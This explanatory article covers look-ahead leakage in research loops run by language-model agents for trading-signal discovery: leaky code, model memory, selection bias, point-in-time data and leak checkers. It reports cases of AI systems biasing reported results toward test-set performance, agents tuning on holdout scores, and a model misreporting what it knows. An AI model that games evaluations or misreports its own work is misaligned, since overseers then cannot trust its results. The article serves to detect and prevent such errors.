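# Preventing look-ahead leakage in research loops run by language-model agents: clean data, holdouts and audit logs

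## How an automated research loop can use information from the future

In a research loop, a language-model agent proposes hypotheses, a program scores them on past data, and the agent uses the scores to guide its next proposals. The agent is software built around a large language model, and it can write formulas or code, call tools and act on the results. Investment researchers use such loops to look for trading signals, and machine-learning researchers use them to improve models. Each pass through the loop is a round, and each hypothesis in testable form is a candidate.

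A good score on past data is evidence only if the test limited the candidate to information available at the time. Look-ahead leakage is the use, at a simulated date, of information that became available only later. Most measurements of it come from quantitative finance, where researchers judge trading rules by backtesting, which means simulating how a rule would have performed in past markets.

*Beyond Prompting* (Huang and Fan, 2026) describes a typical loop for US stocks. In each round, an agent composes formulas from ten price and volume variables, and ordinary code computes every formula for every stock and date. A fixed program measures how well each formula ranked stocks by their next-day returns. Numerical thresholds determine whether the formula is promoted, held for review or retired. The agent reads the record of these outcomes before it proposes more formulas.

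### A running example

Suppose an agent looks for signals that predict next-day stock returns, under the following settings.

| Setting | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Discovery sample | 2010 to 2019, about 2,500 trading days; the agent sees these scores in every round |
| Validation sample | 2020 to 2021, about 500 trading days; these scores decide among the survivors |
| Holdout sample | 2022 to 2025, about 1,000 trading days; reserved for one final test |
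| Budget | 100 trials |
| Language model | Training data runs into 2025 |

A candidate here is a formula that ranks all stocks at the close of each day, for instance by how far each fell over the past week. The formula may draw only on the information set of that day, meaning everything that someone could have known by then. At the close on 3 March 2015 the information set contains that day's prices and every company report already in print. It does not contain the closing prices of 4 March, or the first-quarter earnings that companies announced in late April. (A formal version of the rule requires that a formula's value on a given day stay the same whatever happens to the data after it.)

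The evaluator, a program that the agent is not supposed to change, buys the top-ranked stocks, sells the bottom-ranked ones short, and computes a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a benchmark divided by the variability of that return. If the portfolio gains 0.05 percent a day on average and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.8 percent, the daily ratio is 0.0625. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1. A trial is one scoring of a distinct candidate. Changing the formula's window from five days to six creates a new candidate, so scoring it counts as another trial. A selection gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that a candidate must pass to remain under consideration, such as a Sharpe ratio above 1.0 on discovery and above 0.5 on validation.

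The three samples are there to guard against luck. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, which shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that someone who tries ten worthless strategies on a year of data should expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.57. By the same approximation, 100 independent worthless candidates tested on the ten discovery years should yield a best score of about 0.8. Data that played no part in the search can reveal that such a winner was lucky, but not all studies report setting such data aside. Of the 80 trading systems with closed-loop tests that Xia, You and colleagues (2026) counted in *Agentic Trading*, 50 had a reported split that respected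 the order of time.

### Leakage into candidate generation

Future information can affect the loop's result through candidate generation, by changing what the agent proposes or what a formula computes. It can also affect the result through selection, by changing which candidates the loop keeps, revises or reports. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the other.

The simplest case in generation is a leaky feature. Suppose the agent proposes to compare each stock's price with its five-day average and buy stocks that look cheap, but the code centres the five-day window on the current day, so the average includes the next two closing prices. A stock that closed at 100 on each of the last five days and will close at 104 and 106 on the next two has a centred average of 102. It looks cheap today only because it is about to rise. A window ending today would give an average of 100 and no signal.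 *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar mistake in one of about two dozen search campaigns run with an open-source loop. In that campaign, on hourly bitcoin contracts at the prediction market Kalshi, only one of 138 hypotheses formally passed, and it relied on trading volume from the same window whose outcome it was predicting.

Model memory, the knowledge of past outcomes held in a language model's weights, can leak future information into a test without that information ever appearing in the code. The model in the running example was trained on commentary about the markets of 2022 to 2025, including the long rise of the AI chipmakers, and perhaps on papers about which signals did well in those years. When asked for ideas to test on data from 2010 to 2019, it can propose a formula that favours stocks with the traits of the later winners. Every input to that formula is properly dated,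 but the model used hindsight to choose the formula.

This effect is visible, but how much it matters in practice is still uncertain. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence, including a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when it read company earnings calls from 2019. It also cites a study in which the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51 to 62 percent after the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because markets also change. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026), a report on a system that generates research hypotheses, notes that a model may have absorbed a paper's idea without having read the paper, and that a freeze date cannot block this.

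Constraints on formulas do not prevent this kind of leakage. Huang and Fan forbid any formula from reading future values and use only data up to 2020 to decide which formulas to promote, which is stricter than much of the field. But their search starts from "prior research heuristics and financial intuitions", and a language model updates those heuristics after every round. If that model's training data covered their test period, 2021 to 2024, some of their reported Sharpe ratio of 2.75 for the combined signals could come from hindsight about which formulas to try. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) makes the general point that a workflow can contain properly backtested components while its agentic layer remains exposed to look-ahead bias.

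Retrieved text is the remaining route by which future information can enter the loop. An agent with web access may search for pages from before 2020 and receive a page that its owner updated in 2023. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions each and found such leaks pervasive. Even when a page's date is accurate, its ranking can hint at later events, because the search engine ranks old pages using present-day knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "wuhan" restricted to the years before the pandemic, which prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology.

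Splitting the data by date prevents neither of these leaks. It stops the agent from tuning formulas to the holdout years, but the centred average still uses data from two days ahead on every day of 2022 to 2025, as it does in earlier years. A model trained on information about 2023 can use it even if the evaluator has not opened the 2023 file. Gencay (2026) demonstrated the problem in *What survives honest evaluation?* by planting a feature that contained the next day's return. The resulting strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the design years, 2017 to 2021, and 51.5 on the held-out years, 2022 to 2025. It also scored a perfect 1.00 on the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability that a result exceeds what the best of the same number of worthless trials would typically show. Gencay deliberately chose an extreme case, and anyone who saw a ratio of 35 would suspect an error. A leak that raised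 a signal's Sharpe ratio from 0.3 to 1.2 would be much harder to notice.

A score that comes mainly from luck, by contrast, tends to fall on held-out data. In another of Gencay's experiments, the agent had no access to leaky features, and the best of its 102 recorded trials scored 1.69 on the design years but 0.18 on the held-out years. One of Zhang's campaigns produced a rule for selling options on a Nasdaq-100 fund that scored 2.94 on discovery, 3.34 on validation and 0.26 on the holdout, though the holdout score is based on only 72 trades. Drops like these show that the holdout is working as intended. A score that holds up is harder to interpret, since either a real effect or a leaky feature can produce it.

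### Leakage into selection

Suppose that every formula in the running example is clean and the model remembers nothing. The loop's finalist scores 0.1 on the holdout. The agent finds this score in an output file, lengthens the formula's window and scores it again. After ten versions, one reaches 0.8 and goes into the final write-up. Although no formula read a future price, the agent used the holdout scores to guide its search, so the holdout has become another discovery sample. Ten independent worthless candidates scored on four years of data should produce a best result of about 0.8 (1.57 divided by the square root of four). Ten variants of one formula resemble each other, so the gain from choosing the best would be smaller but still positive.

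A researcher can make the same mistake, even if the agent never sees the holdout, by running the whole loop five times and publishing the run with the best holdout score.

The clearest evidence of this fault in existing agents comes from outside finance. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning studies from idea to finished paper. It used a newly invented task, classifying strings of coloured shapes, so that the models could not have seen it in training, which largely removed memory as a source of bias. Neither system used the test data while training its classifiers. But in both, the reward mechanism that decides which experiments to report had access to test-set results. It systematically favoured experiments that did well on the test set, even where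 training or validation results were weak, and this biased the reported results.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AQuA*, defend against the two routes separately. Their agents can combine only pre-approved operations, which protects the features, and see only validation scores during the search, which protects the final test. The researchers consider the second protection weaker, because a human operator with direct access to the data store could in principle look at the test window.

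### From data snooping to research agents

Econometricians worried about selection long before it was automated. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) defines data snooping as using the same data more than once for inference or for choosing a model, and illustrates it with a swindle. A newsletter writer tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week, the writer repeats this with only the readers who received the correct forecast. If the list starts with 1,024 readers, after ten weeks one reader has seen ten correct forecasts and may be willing to pay for the eleventh.

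White traces the concern to Alfred Cowles, who in 1933 used simulations to test whether investment advisers did better than chance. *Data-Snooping Biases in Tests of Financial Asset Pricing Models* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1990) showed that tests can mislead substantially when researchers sort stocks into portfolios by a characteristic that earlier data had already suggested. White contributed a test of whether the best of many models beats a benchmark, which accounts for how many models the researcher tried.

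Cheap computing then made the problem much larger. Bailey and colleagues gave the name backtest overfitting to trying many configurations until one looks good, and complained that analysts rarely report how many they tried. They calculated that, with five years of data, anyone who tries more than 45 independent configurations is almost certain to find a worthless one with a Sharpe ratio of 1. They also passed on a common objection to holdouts, that the researcher had access to the full sample anyway. This objection is much more serious for a model with training data into 2025 than for a human researcher, who only vaguely remembers which years were good.

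Agents increase the number of trials. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent work on training a small language model for two days, and that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Zhang argues that keeping whatever improves the score is reasonable there, because a lower validation loss usually means a better model. In trading, however, an improved backtest is by default a false discovery, and an agent that proposes thousands of hypotheses a night "industrializes" the old problem.

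Agents also write code that no person may ever read. In an earlier version of AQuA, one agent wrote features and a second reviewed them for look-ahead. The reviewer approved a ratio that divided by the current day's total volume, which nobody can know before the close. The ratio had seemed to compare the volume traded so far that day with a normal day's volume. Guo and colleagues found the error in a manual audit after the feature scored far better than comparable ones. They conclude that the two agents shared a blind spot, and that the reviewer had judged the feature's economic intent rather than the exact data the code used.

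The third change is that past results guide new experiments. *Auto-Alpha* (2026), a recent system for finding stock signals, keeps a library of lessons from successful and failed investigations, which its agent uses to generate new ideas. This helps avoid repeated failures, but Guo and colleagues warn that a leaky experiment with a high score may enter such a library as a successful precedent. In the running example, suppose the centred average appears in an early round and scores 9. The agent records that price relative to a short average works very well, and uses most of its remaining trials on variants that contain the same line of code. A candidate without the leak, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.7, now looks like a failure, so the agent abandons that whole family of ideas. Someone who later corrects the faulty line and rescores the candidates will get accurate numbers for them, but the error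 will already have influenced which candidates the agent tried.

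## Dating the data and checking the code for leaks

To check that a signal uses only information available on its date, a researcher has to know when each piece of data became available and trace those dates through the code that computes the signal.

### Reference time and availability time

Every figure in a financial database has two dates. Its reference time is the date it describes, and its availability time is the first date anyone could have known it. Suppose a company reports on 20 February 2015 that it earned $1.00 per share in its fourth quarter, which ended on 31 December 2014. It then discovers an accounting error and restates the figure as $0.70 on 14 August.

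A backtest that looks up fourth-quarter earnings should get one of three results, depending on the simulated date. On 15 January the figure does not exist yet, so a formula must use third-quarter earnings or nothing. On 3 March the correct value is $1.00, and on 1 September it is $0.70. A database with one row per quarter can supply only one of these results, whereas point-in-time data can supply all three because it stores each version with the period when it was current.

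| Refers to | Earnings per share | Current from | Current until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2014 | $1.00 | 20 February 2015 | 13 August 2015 |
| 31 December 2014 | $0.70 | 14 August 2015 | still current |

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis offers its archive of US economic statistics in the same four columns, as its *Observations by Real-Time Period* explains. According to the bank's *Real-Time Periods*, nearly all requests return the data as known today by default. An agent that downloads figures for 2012 without setting the two date parameters will therefore get them with every later revision included.

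A date alone can also be too coarse. If the company published its report at 5 p.m. on 20 February, an hour after the US stock market closed, a formula computed at that day's close cannot use it.

The condition can be written formally. Let each stored item be a triple (r, v, a), where r is its reference time, v its value and a its availability time. The information set at time t is

D_t = {(r, v, a) : a ≤ t}

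and a signal s_t is free of look-ahead if s_t = f(D_t), for some function f that does not itself draw on later data. The reference time plays no part in the condition. On 3 March 2015 both versions of the earnings figure have r = 31 December 2014, but only the $1.00 version has an a on or before that day. The proviso about f matters because formulas often contain fitted numbers, such as an average or a cut-off. These have availability times too: a number fitted to data up to 2019 was not available in 2012.

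### Common leaks in code

Some leaks inflate a backtest far more than others. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by adding one leak at a time to otherwise identical backtests. The clean version computes signals after the close and buys the top-ranked tenth of stocks at the next day's open. The backtests covered 439 large US stocks and 186 large Chinese stocks from 2016 to 2024, and the clean Sharpe ratios ranged from −0.20 to 0.93. The table shows how much each leak added on average across four types of machine-learning model.

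| Leak | Added to Sharpe ratio, US | Added to Sharpe ratio, China |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling averages that extend three days into the future | 12.10 | 15.68 |
| Full-day data used for a trade at that day's open | 12.04 | 15.94 |
| Links between stocks estimated partly from future returns | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Scaling by full-sample statistics | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Trading at the same close that produced the signal | 0.07 | 0.06 |

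The two large effects both come from letting the model see part of the return it is about to earn. The three small effects are small partly because of how these backtests work, and they can be larger in other settings.

Daily market data can leak information from later in the same day. A row for 3 March holds the opening price, high, low, closing price and total volume, so code that reads the whole row and then buys at the opening price is choosing stocks using information that was not yet available. Even a simple momentum rule, which buys the stocks that rose most over the past 20 days, went from a Sharpe ratio of 0.49 to 5.90 on the US data when those 20 days included the day of the purchase. To confirm the cause, Zhang and colleagues took a linear model's results for 2024 and replaced the high, low, close and volume with values known at the open. The leaky version's Sharpe ratio fell by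 35 on the US data, while the clean version changed only slightly. Using the previous day's row for any trade made before the close fixes the leak.

The one Kalshi hypothesis that passed in Zhang's campaign contained the same error over a shorter period, since it relied on trading volume from the window it was predicting. Nobody knows that volume until the window ends, when the outcome is also known. Zhang lists the case among the failures that the loop's selection gates missed. The gates check for qualities such as profit after costs and stability over time, and a leaky rule can do well on all of them. Zhang's loop now labels any such rule as descriptive only, so it cannot count as evidence.

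Same-day data can also enter through code that seems routine. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on quantitative research, scanned 3,897 agent-written candidates for data not yet known at the open and flagged 627. Of these, 417 actually read the previous day's data. The other 210, all from the same agent configuration, read the day's closing price when checking whether a stock could be traded.

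Full-sample statistics are a less obvious leak. Researchers often rescale a variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate both over 2010 to 2019, a signal for 2012 depends on data from 2019. This added almost nothing in the experiment above, probably because Zhang and colleagues used one mean and one standard deviation per variable for all stocks. Rescaling every stock by the same numbers does not change their ranking. Scaling each stock by its own full-sample mean and standard deviation is more dangerous. A stock that trades at 50 in 2012 and averages 120 over the decade looks far below its mean in 2012 only because its price later rises.

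Cut-offs for discarding extreme values can be even worse. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) accepts that historical backtests need some look-ahead to define their sample, but objects to filters whose thresholds come from the full sample, because no investor could have applied them at the time. It cites work on equity options in which such filters removed the worst-performing observations and raised reported Sharpe ratios from 0.5 to above 5. Suspiciously few bad months in a strategy's results are a symptom of this leak. The fix is to calculate means, standard deviations and cut-offs only from data available at the simulated date.

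Restated figures leak when a database overwrites old values. In the earnings example, the code would read $0.70 in March 2015 and might sell the stock short five months before the company admitted its error. The symptom is a signal based on company accounts that seems to anticipate bad news. The effect may come from only a handful of firms, so it is easy to miss in an average. Delaying all accounting data by three months, a common shortcut, allows for the time companies take to file, but the code still reads the restated figure. The code avoids this leak only if it reads the version that was current on the simulated date.

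The list of stocks is also data that changes over time. If the running example tested today's index members from 2010, it would leave out the companies that went bankrupt or shrank. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) measured the effect on an index of small Indian companies over nine years. The 252 current members returned 26.17 percent a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.16. All 1,437 companies that had belonged to the index at some point returned 21.23 percent with a Sharpe ratio of 1.06. A Sharpe ratio 0.1 higher would not make anyone suspicious. The bias is probably larger for a formula that buys stocks after a fall, like one in the running example, because every stock in a list of survivors recovered well enough to stay on it. The fix is a dated membership list that includes companies that later disappeared, along with their final losses. Xia and colleagues found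 some control for survivorship in 48 of their 80 trading systems.

Joining prices to earnings by reference time is a simple programming mistake that makes every company's earnings available too early. The $1.00 figure, for example, enters the simulation on 31 December, seven weeks before the company published it. The strategy then appears to profit from announcements just before they happen. An as-of join prevents this by picking, for each simulated date, the latest item whose availability time has already passed. Intraday data can leak in the same way. Many price files label an hour by its start, so the row marked 10:00 contains trades made up to 10:59.

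Array positions can also leak future prices, and *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) notes that formulas written by language models are particularly prone to this. In NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical arrays, a negative position counts backwards from the end. A formula that looks back 200 days from day 50 therefore reads position −150, which holds the price from 150 days before the end of the file. In the running example, a signal for early 2010 would then use a price from 2019. The program raises no error, and only the first 200 of about 2,500 days are affected. The fix is to produce no signal until enough history exists.

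The last common leak is in the trade rather than the signal. The running example ranks stocks at the close. If the evaluator also buys at that close, it uses a price that had to be final before the ranking could be computed. Zhang and colleagues found that this hardly mattered, but their models predicted returns over 5 and 20 days. It can matter more for a formula that buys the latest losers. Suppose buyers offer 99.95 for a stock and sellers ask 100.05. If the last trade of the day is a sale at 99.95, the stock seems to have dipped, and the evaluator buys it at 99.95, although a real buyer would have paid 100.05. The next day's last trade is equally likely to be at either price, so the average closing price is 100. The evaluator therefore records an average gain of 0.05 percent without any real change in price. That is as large as the daily gain that gave the running example its Sharpe ratio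 of about 1. Trading at the next day's open removes most of this problem.

Current agents often leak future information into a backtest when they build it themselves. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked four coding agents to find their own data on the web and test an investor's strategy without using anything after a set date. Programs then checked that no row of data was later than the cutoff, that every trade came on a later date than its signal, and that companies had already announced any accounting figures used. Of 120 sessions, 55 kept their data within the cutoff and 63 traded only after their signals. The failures overstate the leakage, because a session that delivered nothing to check also failed, and 70 percent of the agents' turns ran into a five-minute time limit. But even among the 35 sessions whose results satisfied the simulated client, 15 had used data from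 after the cutoff or traded before the signal.

### Changing the future and running the code again

A program can search code for signs of some of these errors. *SysTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark for trading code written by language models, scans each submission for operations that shift data backwards in time, for array positions ahead of the current one, and for words such as "future" and "peek". It treats a match only as a warning, because code may legitimately look ahead to calculate the return that a signal was meant to predict. It therefore also wraps the market data in a layer that stops the trading code if it tries to read past the current moment.

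A more general test follows from the formal condition that a signal depend only on the information set of its day. If the condition holds, changing later data cannot change the signal. The detector in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* computes a formula on full random price histories and again on versions cut off at several earlier dates. The values must be identical wherever the versions overlap. The centred average from the running example fails because a file that ends on 3 March has no prices for 4 and 5 March, which changes the average for 3 March.

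This version of the test can miss leaks because it counts only the rows after a certain date as future data. The restated $0.70 is stored in the row for 31 December 2014, so cutting the file at 3 March leaves it in place and the formula passes. To catch the restatement, the test has to remove or change data according to its availability time.

Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, makes this stricter version into a definition. Take two sets of input data, I and I′, that are identical in every item available by time t and may differ in any way after that. Let d_t(I) be the decision that a pipeline makes at time t when it runs on I, where a pipeline is the whole chain of steps from stored data to decision. The pipeline is look-ahead-free if

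d_t(I) = d_t(I′)

for every time t and every such pair. Fonseca took the idea from computer security, where a program counts as safe if changing its secret inputs never changes what an outsider can observe. In a backtest, the future takes the place of the secret.

The definition covers every date and every change, but a practical test can try only some of them. If the formula leaks on one day a month and the test samples other days, the leak goes unnoticed. It also goes unnoticed if the formula buys only when tomorrow's return exceeds 5 percent and the test changes that return from 1 percent to 2 percent. A changed decision therefore proves a leak, but passing the test is only weak evidence that the code has none.

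The test also does not check the price at which the evaluator trades. A ranking can use only data available at the close even if buying at the closing price was impossible. Preventing such trades requires a separate rule, such as the one in *FINCosmos* that every trade must come after its signal.

### Following dates through a pipeline

Fonseca's alternative is to analyse the pipeline without running it. For each intermediate result, a checker works out a bound, written φ, on the availability time of anything that could have influenced it. The main rules are short:

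- A stored item has a bound equal to its availability time.
- A calculation has the latest bound among its inputs, φ = max(φ₁, …, φₙ).
- A point-in-time read as of date A has the bound A, since it can return nothing that became available later.
- Attaching a new date label to a result leaves its bound unchanged.
- A decision at time t is acceptable only if φ ≤ t.

Programmers often change the dates on a table to line it up with another, which can accidentally hide a leak. The rule about labels deals with this. Suppose the code divides the closing price of 3 March 2015 by the restated earnings of $0.70 and labels the result "3 March". The price has a bound of 3 March and the earnings have a bound of 14 August. The ratio therefore has a bound of 14 August, whatever its label, because it depends on what the company announced in August. A check of the labels alone would accept the ratio, but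 Fonseca's checker rejects it. If the code instead reads the earnings as of 3 March, it gets $1.00, the ratio's bound is 3 March, and the checker accepts it.

No checker can do this for every possible pipeline, because Fonseca proves that the property is undecidable. The proof builds a pipeline around an arbitrary computer program and simulates one more step of that program each day. The pipeline labels tomorrow's price as available today only if the simulated program has finished, so it leaks if and only if the program eventually finishes. A perfect leak checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 is impossible. A search can still find a leak where one exists, since a single changed decision is enough to prove it, but there is no equivalent general procedure for confirming that a pipeline is clean.

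The proof relies on the pipeline using the values of some data to calculate when other data became available, which is unusual. Fonseca argues that real pipelines do not need to do this, because the source sets the date of a filing or the end of a trading session. A company may file later when its results are bad, but the pipeline can read the recorded filing date. Suppose a pipeline uses only recorded dates, constants, the current date, fixed lags, and the earliest or latest of a fixed number of these. Fonseca proves that every such pipeline the checker accepts is free of look-ahead, and that the checker needs only a single pass, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the pipeline. Measurements on pipelines of 10 to 100,000 steps closely matched this. The checker slowed down sharply only when the rules for availability were very convoluted.

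### How the methods compare

Fonseca compared the static checker with two tests that run the code, using 53 small pipelines, of which 33 contained a planted leak and 20 were clean. The two-run test changes future data at sampled dates, and the tiling test computes the results on shifted windows of the data and compares them. *DataFlow* (Saggese and Smith, 2025) uses tiling in a framework for processing data streams. The framework records when each input became known and checks that the output stays the same however the history is divided, provided each piece contains enough of the past.

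| Method | Leaks missed, of 33 | Clean pipelines rejected, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Static checker | 0 | 15 |
| Two-run test | 18 | 0 |
| Tiling test | 33 | 0 |

Fonseca designed the leaks to be hard to detect, so these rates do not show how often each method would fail on ordinary code. Some leaks occur between the sampled dates, some pass through a threshold that the test does not happen to cross, and some involve a changed label. The experiment shows that tests which run the code can miss such leaks. Those tests are still useful, since cutting the data at 3 March exposes the centred average. The proof predicts the checker's perfect score, so the score mainly confirms that the software matches the theory.

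In a smaller but more realistic experiment on commercial market data, Fonseca tested four clean pipelines and five leaky versions of them, with errors such as using restated figures and limiting the universe to survivors. The checker accepted all four clean pipelines and rejected all five leaky ones. A two-run test found no leak in the accepted pipelines and confirmed four of the five rejections. It missed a leak in weekly data because the error did not change which row the code selected on the sampled dates.

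The static checker raises false alarms. The 15 clean pipelines it rejected either subtract a future value from itself or pass a future value to an operation that ignores it. The checker does not look inside calculations, so it assumes that any input can affect the result. Few people would write code like these examples, but the checker would also reject a function that receives a full price history and selects the past portion internally. Fonseca suggests that a researcher can clear such cases with an annotation in the code. In a research loop, the agent should not write the annotation, because it could then approve its own leaks.

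The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the checker cannot verify, including that source timestamps are correct. If a data vendor replaces the $1.00 with $0.70 and keeps the date of 20 February, the checker accepts the restated figure, and a two-run test based on the same dates will miss it too. The guarantee applies only to pipelines written in, or faithfully translated into, Fonseca's small formal language. An agent's ordinary Python code would need such a translation first. Alternatively, the agent could work in a restricted language that cannot express these leaks.

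Finally, every calculation must be pure, meaning it uses only the inputs passed to it. A function that opens another file or queries a website breaks this rule. So does a function that uses a language model to rate a news story from 2015, because the answer also depends on weights trained on later text, and no timestamp in the pipeline records that dependence.

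## Testing whether the model already knows the outcome

Code can pass every check for look-ahead and still implement an idea that came from hindsight. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* gave four language models the code of 30 formulas that its agent had found, and asked whether any formula used data from after the date it was computed for. All 120 verdicts were "clean". But the question concerned only the code, so the verdicts give no information about why the agent proposed those 30 formulas and not others.

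The model in the running example may have been trained on text that reveals which companies rose in 2022, and this may influence the formulas it chooses. Neither the two-run test nor the static checker can detect that influence, because both examine only the data that a formula uses.

### Forecasts and proposals

A language model's memory of past events can affect the research at two points. Some programs ask the model for a forecast, such as whether a headline from 2021 is good news for a stock, and the model may recall what the stock did next, which alters its forecast for that company on that date. In a research loop, the model more often writes a formula and ordinary code computes its values, so memory alters which formulas the agent proposes. For example, the agent may propose a signal in the first round because the model recalls a 2023 paper reporting that the signal had worked since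 2005.

Memory is much easier to test for in a forecast about one company on one date than in a formula applied to thousands of stocks over ten years. For the forecast, a researcher can ask the model separately whether it recalls what happened. That question is less useful for a formula, because the model can have learned that a type of signal did well without recalling a single price.

Some prior knowledge is also legitimate. Well-known papers on momentum appeared in the 1990s, so a researcher in 2010 could have proposed a momentum formula, but knowing how well momentum did after 2010 would be hindsight. A test of proposals must therefore establish when an idea, or the evidence for it, became available. Most existing tests cover only forecasts.

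### Asking about past markets

The simplest test is to ask the model what happened. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 with 2,000 questions about the period from January 2022 to June 2023. Some questions asked for a stock's price on a given day, with full marks for an answer within 1 percent and half marks within 3 percent. Others asked about trends, the effects of events, or which stocks had moved most. Average scores ranged from 85 percent on prices to 93 percent on the effects of events. The price questions give stronger evidence that the models remember outcomes, because a model could infer that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter hurt Tesla's shares but could hardly guess that NVIDIA closed at $229.73 on 15 March 2022.

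All these questions predate GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023, so the experiment lacks a comparison with outcomes the model could not have seen. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) makes that comparison for GPT-5.6 Luna. With no market data in the prompt, the model guessed how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. After the model's cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and its 95 percent confidence interval included zero.

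A model that can recall an outcome may not profit from it. Wang also ran trading agents built on six models through the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026. All six models had cutoffs after 2022, so they may have remembered two of the three periods. Yet none of the 91 runs produced a significant return beyond what the agent's exposure to the market and to styles such as growth would explain.

Asking a model whether it knows something is much less reliable than asking for the fact itself. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 multiple-choice questions about US economic statistics, stock prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. A model can often answer such questions by repeating last month's figure, so for numerical facts the study counted only questions where doing so gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score about 27 percent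 on the remaining questions.

GPT-5 answered 76 percent of this set correctly, but it claimed to know only 38 percent of all the facts. Of the facts it said it did not know, it got 61 percent right. It correctly picked Intel's closing price for January 2021, $55.51, but labelled the answer a guess. When Qian and colleagues told it to answer as if the date were the end of the previous month, its claims to know the outcome in advance fell from 39 percent to 1 percent, while its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 percent. An agent's statement that it used only information from before 2020 is therefore very weak evidence that it did.

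### Comparing results before and after the cutoff

If memory inflates a result, the result should get worse when the test uses data from after the model's training cutoff. Li and colleagues ran five published trading agents, all using GPT-4o, on Nasdaq-100 stocks from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. They chose these periods because the market rose by similar amounts, 13.8 and 13.4 percent. From the first period to the second, the agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62 percent and their total returns by 50 to 72 percent.

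Two periods with the same market return can still differ in how well they suit a strategy. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from half a year of data also has a standard error of about 1.4 (1 divided by the square root of 0.5). The decline across all five agents is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the same model on the same stocks in the same two periods.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) used almost the same periods but added simple trading rules that don't use a language model. Each strategy traded five large technology stocks. The table shows each strategy's alpha in percentage points. Alpha here means the strategy's return minus the return from buying and holding the five stocks.

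| Strategy | Alpha, April to September 2021 | Alpha, July to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents using DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Agents using Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Agents using Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
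| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

Buying recent losers and choosing portfolio weights at random don't rely on memory of later prices, yet the performance of both strategies fell by more than 10 points after the cutoff. The language models' performance fell further, while three models built without information from after January 2020 showed no drop. Both results are consistent with memory. But with five stocks and one period on each side of the cutoff, different market conditions in the two periods could explain much of the result.

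In a research loop, a lucky score also falls on new data. In the running example, that drop should appear at the start of the holdout in 2022, and the model's memory would cause a second drop at its training cutoff in 2025. If the cutoff were in mid-2025, only half a year of the holdout would come after it. Over such a short period, a formula with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 could easily score anywhere between −1.8 and 3.8, so the second drop would be almost impossible to detect.

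An important advantage of the comparison for research loops is that it is sensitive to memory in proposals. A signal chosen because it succeeded up to 2025 no longer benefits from that selection afterwards, even if the model never recalled a price. However, the result cannot separate this effect from memory in forecasts or from a change in the market.

### Testing whether recall improves a forecast

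Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test that works within the years a model remembers. It begins with a recall query that contains a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asks whether the closing price went up or down that day. The permitted answers are "up", "down" and "unknown". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers can read off how strongly it leans towards each answer. They define lookahead propensity as

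LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model commits to a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". In July 2020, for example, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its stock rose as much as 318 percent. Given only the company and the date, Llama-3.3-70B assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

In a separate prompt, the same model reads a news headline and rates it as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the stock. Gao and colleagues then fit a regression for the return r of stock i on the next day:

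r_{i,t+1} = α_i + λ_t + φ·LLM_{i,t} + η·LAP_{i,t+1} + δ·(LLM_{i,t} × LAP_{i,t+1}) + u_{i,t+1}

The terms α_i and λ_t absorb average differences between companies and between dates, and u is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient φ measures how well the rating predicts the return when the model recalls nothing. The interaction coefficient δ measures how much that prediction improves as recall increases. If the model used only the headline, recall should make no difference, so δ should be zero.

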